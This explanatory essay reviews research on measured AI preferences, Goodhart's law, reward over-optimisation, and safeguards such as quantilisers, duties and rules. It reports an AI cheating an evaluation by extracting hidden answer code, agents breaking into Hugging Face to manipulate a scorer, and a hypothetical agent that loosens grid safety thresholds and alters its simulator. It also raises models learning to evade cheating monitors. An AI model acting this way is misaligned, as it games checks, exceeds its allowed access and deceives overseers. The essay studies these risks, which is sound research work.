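The team had checked that the utilities stayed much the same when they translated or reworded the questions, added typos, or put the questions after long computer logs. None of these changes gave the model a different task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices while the models wrote a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no stated task. They used 50 of the outcomes and let the models reason before answering.

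The broad order hardly changed between contexts, and the rankings from any two had an average correlation of 0.96, since saving lives ranked above money and money above debt almost everywhere. But 60.8 per cent of the outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least two contexts. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. The rate between money and human lives varied by a factor of 1.89. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script and for none in the other contexts.

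Some of the extreme shifts may come from the arithmetic. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" at zero, and a ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero. And a model choosing an example for a Reddit post may be predicting what suits Reddit, which the study doesn't separate from a change in preferences. That distinction doesn't matter, though, for forecasting what the model will write.

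Wording alone can determine the result of a study that relies on one prompt. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment on the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person and saves several. The original prompt, "Should I pull the lever?", can trigger refusals. With a reworded prompt, GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer 99 to 100 per cent of the time, like OpenAI's reasoning models.

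### Do preferred outcomes work as incentives?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models put more effort into winning outcomes they prefer, as people usually do. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes covered four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and adopting various policies. For each model and domain, they set aside 5 per cent of the pairs and predicted the choices from utilities fitted to other pairs. The predictions were right 94.4 per cent of the time on average and never less than 88.9 per cent, so the original finding of coherent choices holds up.

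They then gave the models four writing tasks: essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese to English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in that outcome, with one outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. There were 75 pairs for every combination of model, task and domain, or 8,400 in all. Three other language models, which didn't see the outcomes, compared the two texts from each pair in both orders and voted for the better one or a tie.

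Texts written for preferred outcomes won 51.2 per cent of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. If those outcomes worked as incentives, the share should have been well over half. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The table compares this result with those of three other changes to the prompt.

| Difference between the two prompts | Text counted as winning | Share of wins | 95% confidence interval |
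| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred or less preferred outcome | Preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| With or without an appeal for maximum effort | With the appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" or "a skilled essayist" (or the equivalent) | "World-class" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | Harmful outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The models had room to respond to an incentive, since the appeal for effort produced better texts than the ordinary prompt in 25 of the 28 combinations. But texts written for preferred outcomes did no better than those from the ordinary prompt, winning 48.6 per cent of the time. Larger gaps in utility didn't reliably help, and neither did letting the models reason first, which Zhou and Ackerman tried on the essays. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't improve the writing compared with a competition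 that had nothing at stake.

The judges reached a decision on only 3,865 of the 8,400 pairs, so they could have missed a subtle effect. The appeal for effort is also an instruction, which developers train models to follow, so it shows that the test can detect better writing but not that any incentive can produce it. The harmful outcomes are a closer comparison because the stated consequence did change the quality there, but Zhou and Ackerman chose outcomes that training had probably taught the models to avoid. They also left out the most advanced models because of the cost.

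### Separating what a model believes from what it minds

A choice depends on beliefs as well as preferences. Suppose a medical system classifies a patient as healthy. If it assigns illness a probability of 0.2, it is acting as if a missed illness is less than four times as bad as a false alarm, because at four times the expected harms would be equal (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). If it assigns a probability of 0.02, the same classification only shows that it is treating a missed illness as less than 49 times as bad. A researcher therefore has to know the probability to infer from the classification how the system weighs the two errors.

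Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, therefore asked for the two separately. They gave models descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes or a childhood fever, or of infants who were crying. In one conversation the model stated the probability p of the condition. In another it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The expected costs of these choices are

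- diagnosing the condition: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- ruling it out: p × cost of a missed illness
- deferring: cost of deferring

The team assumed that the lower an option's expected cost, the more likely a model is to choose it, and found the costs that made each model's actual decisions most probable. They also asked each model what costs it would use. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the relevant probabilities, picked out the decision the model made.

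| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs when the prompt included the model's own probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The costs that the models state predict their decisions poorly. The fitted costs do better, but they have an advantage because the team tested them on the same decisions it used to fit them. In some settings the models also deferred almost every time. If a model always deferred, a deferral cost of zero would predict its decisions with 100 per cent accuracy but reveal very little about how it weighs a missed illness against a false alarm.

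In the last column, the only addition to the prompt was a probability that the same model had given in a separate conversation, yet the model deferred less and the implied penalty for deferring rose. A fixed penalty should not change when the model is told its own estimate.

Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use. The implied costs usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much, and sometimes they moved the wrong way. The team predicted how much a model would improve if it fully adopted the new costs, and these predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement. Using costs refitted after the instruction raised the correlation to 0.91, but this only explains the decisions after the fact, because the costs were fitted to those same decisions. When the team gave the models accurate probabilities instead, the prediction that assumed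 fixed costs failed, with a correlation of −0.26.

### Where preferences do affect behaviour

Other experiments found effects outside forced choices. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate obscure quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user asked for the most accurate figure but also mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad one otherwise. Half of the trials reversed the sides. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model's estimates would favour the good cause about half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured it about 90 per cent of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58 per cent.

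The bias was at or near its strongest even when the estimate decided only whether the user and a friend had to run 200 metres naked. In another test, several models made supposedly random picks between leisure activities, but tended to pick the ones they had said they preferred. Betley and colleagues don't claim that models pursue these values in every context.

Zhou and Ackerman cite a similarly mixed result by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but did not consistently predict their task performance. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models gave considerable weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when answering standard preference questions, but less weight to both when making choices in strategic games.

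### Three readings of the evidence

These results could mean that models have values, that the fitted utility function only summarises their answers to one kind of question, or that more capable models have more coherent preferences but act on them only in some settings.

| Reading | What it predicts | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models have values | The same utilities affect behaviour wherever the output affects the outcome | Utilities that change with the task or have no effect on it |
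| The function summarises one kind of answer | Accurate forecasts of similar answers and chance-level forecasts of other behaviour | Utilities that predict a different kind of behaviour |
| Coherence grows with capability but guides action only in some settings | Better fits in larger models, and effects in the same settings across models | Effects with no consistent pattern across settings |

The writing competition is strong evidence against the view that models have values in the ordinary sense, because offering them the outcomes they ranked highest as prizes made no difference to their work. A defender could say that models also have other dispositions, such as writing to a similar standard whatever the prize, and that these outweigh their preferences in such tasks. That is possible, but the utilities would then predict little until somebody had measured those dispositions.

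If the utility function only summarised forced choices, it should not help predict free answers, donation advice or random picks between activities, but it does help with some of these. One could reply that these are all implicitly choices between options. The giraffe estimates are harder to explain this way because the user asked for a number. However, Betley and colleagues inferred the preference for good causes from the estimates themselves, so this experiment doesn't show that a fitted utility function would have predicted them.

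The evidence best fits the view that preferences guide models' actions only in some settings, but almost any result would fit that view unless the settings are specified. The studies suggest that preferences matter when a model's output directly selects or sways the outcome, but not when they could affect it only through the quality of a long piece of writing. A possible exception is an exploratory test by Betley and colleagues, in which models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

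It is also uncertain whether more capable models make more coherent choices. Mazeika and colleagues found more coherent choices in larger models, but when Trhlik and colleagues tested five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the small Llama-3.1-8B was the least. A more capable model may be both more consistent within a task and better at adapting its answers to different tasks.

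An experiment that combined these methods could separate the three readings. Researchers would fit a model's utilities, then let the same pair of outcomes depend on a direct choice, an estimate near a threshold, the quality of an essay and the completion of a long task. They would then train the model to reverse its forced choices between those outcomes and repeat the tests. If the model has values and the training changed them, its behaviour should reverse in all four settings. If the utility function only summarises its forced choices, only the direct choices should reverse. If preferences guide action in some settings, the reversal should appear only in those settings. Running the experiment on models of several sizes would show whether preferences guide action in more settings as capability increases.

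Until somebody does this, a developer who wants to forecast a model's decisions should fit its utilities to decisions in the task it will perform, with the prompt it will receive. For example, a hospital could use Yamin and colleagues' method on its own cases, but would have to fit the costs again if it started adding probabilities to the prompt.

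## What happens when a machine maximises a flawed measure

Suppose a machine compares 100 options that are all worth 0. Its estimates are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The machine picks the option with the highest estimate, which averages about 2.5, and gets 0. Overestimated options are more likely to be chosen, so the chosen option's estimate is usually too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who takes estimates at face value and chooses the highest should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased.

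The disappointment grows with the number of options. It averages 0.85 standard errors with three options, 2.0 with 30 and 4.9 with a million, and for a large number of options n it is roughly √(2 log n) standard errors. It is smaller when the options' true values differ. If the true values of three options are one standard error apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard errors and the machine picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 for this case because of an error in its simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

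Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards the value of a typical option. If true values follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, and an estimate has a standard error of e, then

corrected estimate = m + (estimate − m) × s² / (s² + e²)

Suppose m is 0 and s is 1. An option with an estimate of 3 and a standard error of 1 falls to 1.5, while one with an estimate of 4 and a standard error of 3 falls to 0.4. The machine should therefore choose the first, although the second had the higher estimate. As titotal points out in *The best cause will disappoint you*, an option can overtake a better one just because its estimate is more uncertain.

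If every estimate is equally noisy, the correction doesn't change the ranking. The option the machine chooses tends to turn out worse than estimated, but it is still the best choice the machine could have made. Maximising does harm only when the errors are worst among the options that look best.

### When a wider search makes things worse

In this hypothetical example, a machine measures an average of 999 options in every 1,000 perfectly. The true values of those options follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because of a flaw in the measure, every other option scores 10 when its true value is −10. The table shows what happens as the machine searches more options and takes the one with the highest score.

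| Options searched | Chance that the search includes a flawed option | Average measured value of the choice | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 3% | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −5.1 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 10.0 | −10.0 |

The measure is equally accurate in every row. A wide search does badly because it is more likely to find a flawed option, and the machine always picks a flawed option when it finds one. The measured value keeps rising, so somebody who watched only that column would think the machine was improving.

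This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### Leaving out something that matters

A measure can also fail because it omits something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give the example of a system that recommends content to users. True utility is the sum of four amounts its designers care about: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise revenue plus engagement.

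Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Measured utility | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The incomplete measure works well at first, because revenue and engagement start low and the system can raise them without giving up much else. True utility peaks when all four amounts are equal. After that, each gain in measured utility lowers true utility, and the last 0.1 lowers it by almost 2 units.

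In this example the damage stops when diversity and well-being reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases in which an omitted good can fall much further. It assumes that

- true utility rises with every good, and having more of any good uses up more of a limited resource;
- the measure rises with each good it includes, but omits at least one;
- the machine raises the measure as far as it will go; and
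- a large enough change to the world in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

Diminishing returns usually satisfy the last assumption. The theorem then implies that the machine will end up at or below any given level of utility, however low, if an omitted good can fall far enough. This is true whichever goods the designers include and whatever route the machine takes.

The assumption about resources is the easiest to doubt. It implies that giving up some of an omitted good always allows more of a listed one. If unhappy users left the site, harming their well-being would also reduce revenue, so the system would protect their well-being, but only as far as doing so increased revenue.

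### How much information would a safe objective need?

Designers could try to close the gaps by describing what they want in more detail. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates a minimum for how much detail this would take. The paper calls an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes regardless of how they came about, and deontological if it scores actions directly, for instance by how closely they imitate a person's.

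One example is a coding agent that manages an electricity grid. Its objective rewards fewer power cuts and passing periodic simulation tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Catastrophe requires a machine that is good at achieving its objective. An incompetent agent would be harmless here because nobody would accept its code, just as a robot controlled by a neural network with randomly set parameters falls over.

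For a highly capable machine with an objective fixed in advance, the minimum is

bits of information ≥ (1/p) × [V log(V/ε) + (1 − V) log((1 − V)/(1 − ε))]

with logarithms in base 2. Here V is the average utility that counts as safe, on a scale that runs up to 1, and ε is roughly what the machine would achieve by maximising a random objective. Before anyone knows what the world is like, p is the highest chance that a capable machine could bring about any particular outcome. Designers have to cover many outcomes because most will turn out to be unattainable.

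If V is 0.5 and ε is 0.001, the bracketed part is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designers need at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot to write by hand but much less than the text that language models learn from. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger totals, perhaps terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. But they interpret the bracketed part as reflecting the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, so it reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

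The proof also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome tells you nothing about the value of others, or at least of those outside its group. People's values seem more regular than that. The result is therefore stronger evidence against patching an objective one loophole at a time than against the existence of an adequate objective.

### Measuring over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far developers can optimise a language model against a reward model before the results get worse. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on the gold model's choices between pairs of replies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the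 results with the gold model.

They used reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n replies and the proxy picks one. To measure how far either method had moved the model, the team used the KL divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's replies. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score R followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

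reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 replies. By d = 5 the whole gain has disappeared. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

In the experiments, the gold score eventually fell while the proxy score kept rising, so the proxies must have had some error other than independent, normally distributed noise. If that noise were the only error, the Bayesian correction would apply, and a higher proxy score would always mean a higher gold score on average.

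Larger proxy reward models and more data both helped. But a penalty on the KL divergence had only the same effect as stopping training early, and did not raise the gold score at a given divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall when developers trained models directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

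In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data. They prove that in a simplified model, with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K,

gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. This has the same form as the √(2 log n) in the optimiser's curse, because the task is again to pick the best of many random draws. If K is much smaller than log(pM), the developer wastes information, and if it is much larger, she risks over-optimising.

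To test this, the team used a gold model with 70 billion weights, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The peak gain rose almost linearly with √(log M), which accounted for 95 to 99 per cent of the variation. For the smallest proxies, log M fitted about equally well. Under either formula, extra data brings rapidly diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40 per cent, and doubling it from its value at 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons.

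These peaks show what a developer could achieve by stopping at the right moment, but the researchers found that moment by using the gold model, which a developer serving real people doesn't have. Aouad and colleagues also leave tests with human preferences and full training to future work.

### When models exploit the score

Evaluators rely on measures too. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids, more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

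| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It concluded from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, so the highest estimate probably reflects the test more than the model's ability.

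In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeated OpenAI's explanation that the agents did it to steal the solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found instead that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the test's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says the agents had already found a way to cheat and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. Hiding the solutions better would therefore not have removed their reason for attacking.

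Punishing cheating creates another measure that can fail. If developers train a model until their monitors find no more cheating, the model may have stopped cheating or learned to avoid detection. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, partly for this reason.

### Keeping the machine uncertain

One remedy is for the machine to treat its utility function as an estimate and consult people about it. Suppose an action has a utility of 10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2, depending on what people want. Acting immediately has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If asking reduces utility by 1 and the person will veto a bad action, asking first has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. The machine therefore asks, and has a reason to accept a veto.

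The machine will stop asking if it becomes more than about 97 per cent sure that the action is good, because the expected benefit of an answer is then smaller than the loss from asking. That is reasonable if its confidence is justified. But if its model of people leaves out what they really want, more evidence can make it confident in the wrong answer. The machine may also have good reason to doubt people's answers. In this example, acting without asking is better if those answers are wrong more than 36 per cent of the time.

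Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a version in which people update the measure at regular intervals, each time listing the goods that would add the most utility for the resources used. For the recommender, these are revenue and engagement at first, and diversity and well-being if the system overshoots. True utility then rises as long as the machine doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can react. Without a limit on waste, the worst case is so bad that the safest choice is to switch the machine off immediately.

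### Choosing at random among good options

Another remedy is to limit how hard the machine searches. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, a machine that picks at random from, say, the top 10 per cent of options instead of taking the best. Suppose it considers 10,000 options like those in the earlier table, about ten of them flawed. The top tenth contains 1,000 options, so the chance of picking a flawed one is about 1 per cent. The average true value of its choice is about 1.6, compared with −10 for the maximiser.

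A quantiliser that picks from the top fraction q of options is at most 1/q times as likely to choose any given option as a machine that picks from all the options at random. With q at 0.1, no disaster becomes more than ten times as likely. Best-of-n sampling with n = 10 has the same tenfold limit. Marklund and colleagues prove a related result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, a machine pursuing an objective with very little information can still improve on uninformed behaviour if the designers limit its capabilities by the right amount.

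A quantiliser gives up the best options along with the worst, and it is only as safe as the options it starts from. If a random plan would cause a disaster one time in 100, choosing from the top tenth could raise the risk to one in ten. The risk adds up over repeated choices, as it does with rare harmful outputs.

### Penalising side effects

A designer who can't list everything that matters could tell the machine to pursue its goal while changing as little else as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an ideal version in which the machine holds constant every good that the measure omits. Any gain in the measure is then a real gain, provided the measure values the listed goods correctly.

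This restriction can prevent the machine from making any improvement. If the recommender has to keep diversity and well-being at 7, it cannot increase revenue and engagement together, so true utility stays at 16 although 20 is possible. Combining the restriction with regular updates solves this. People first let the system trade diversity for revenue while everything else stays fixed, which brings diversity and revenue to 5. They then let it trade well-being for engagement, which brings those to 5 as well and raises true utility to 20.

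But those people would have to know about all four goods, and the problem began because designers couldn't put them all into the measure. Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal needs no such list. It penalises the machine for any difference between the world as it is likely to be and the world as it would have been without the machine. The difficulty is then how to measure that difference. A cure for a disease changes the world a great deal, so a machine with a large penalty might withhold it, while one with a small penalty might cause a harmful side effect that scored as a minor change.

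### Rules and duties

Rules exclude some actions no matter how highly they score. For example, the operators of the electricity grid could forbid the agent from changing safety thresholds or the simulator without approval. A rule like this is easy to check, and it leaves the agent fewer actions to compare when there isn't time to compare them all.

However, adding rules to a maximiser may only delay the failure. Suppose a set of rules removes nine in ten of the flawed options in the earlier table. With 1,000 options, the average true value rises from −5.1 to 2.0. With 10,000, it falls back to −4.9, because the machine searches widely enough to find the loopholes that remain. Marklund and colleagues similarly argue that designers can usually patch a particular failure in an objective once they know about it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

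Several duties can work better than a list of forbidden acts. Suppose the recommender still maximises revenue plus engagement, but also has a duty to keep diversity and well-being at 4 or more. It then reaches about 5.8 each for revenue and engagement, and 4 each for diversity and well-being. True utility is 19.7, close to the maximum of 20. Designers can set these minimums with a rough idea of the lowest acceptable level of each good, without knowing exactly how much of one good is worth giving up for another.

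The duties still have to cover what matters. If the designers forget to include well-being, the system drives it to zero and true utility falls to 17. Duties can also conflict. If the machine can't meet two minimum standards at once, it needs a way to decide which matters more, which brings back part of the problem of measuring utility.

### Do rules abandon consequentialism?

Whether a machine that follows fixed rules is still consequentialist depends on why it has them. A designer who forbids changes to the simulator because she expects better results still uses consequences as her criterion, with the rule as her decision procedure. She would drop the rule if she learned that it did more harm than good. If she would keep it whatever the results, she has given up consequentialism.

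A consequentialist often has good reason to choose rules. Suppose a program that follows a few simple rules reliably achieves a true value of 1. In the earlier table, a maximiser that searches 30 options does better, with 1.7, but one that searches 1,000 does far worse. People are usually told to follow rules because they calculate badly, but a machine may need rules because it searches well enough to find options that its measure scores too highly.

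This would change if the measure improved as fast as the search widened. With best-of-n sampling, K is about log n − 1, so Aouad and colleagues' result suggests that each doubling of the options searched requires about twice as many comparisons. Collecting them might be feasible for a chatbot, but for decisions about a power grid or an epidemic, there may be no way to collect even a few hundred reliable comparisons of the outcomes.

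Rules have a drawback as well. Marklund and colleagues point out that a designer can reward a machine for curing cancer without knowing how to do it, whereas a machine that only imitates people can't go far beyond what they know. A consequentialist should therefore allow more maximising where people can check the result and undo mistakes, and rely more on rules where they can't.

So consequentialism often recommends that an agent follow rules if it predicts and measures badly. Designers still have to predict which rules will work best, but this is easier than predicting the effects of every action because they can compare a few sets of rules over many cases. However, those cases may not include the rare disasters that the rules are meant to prevent.
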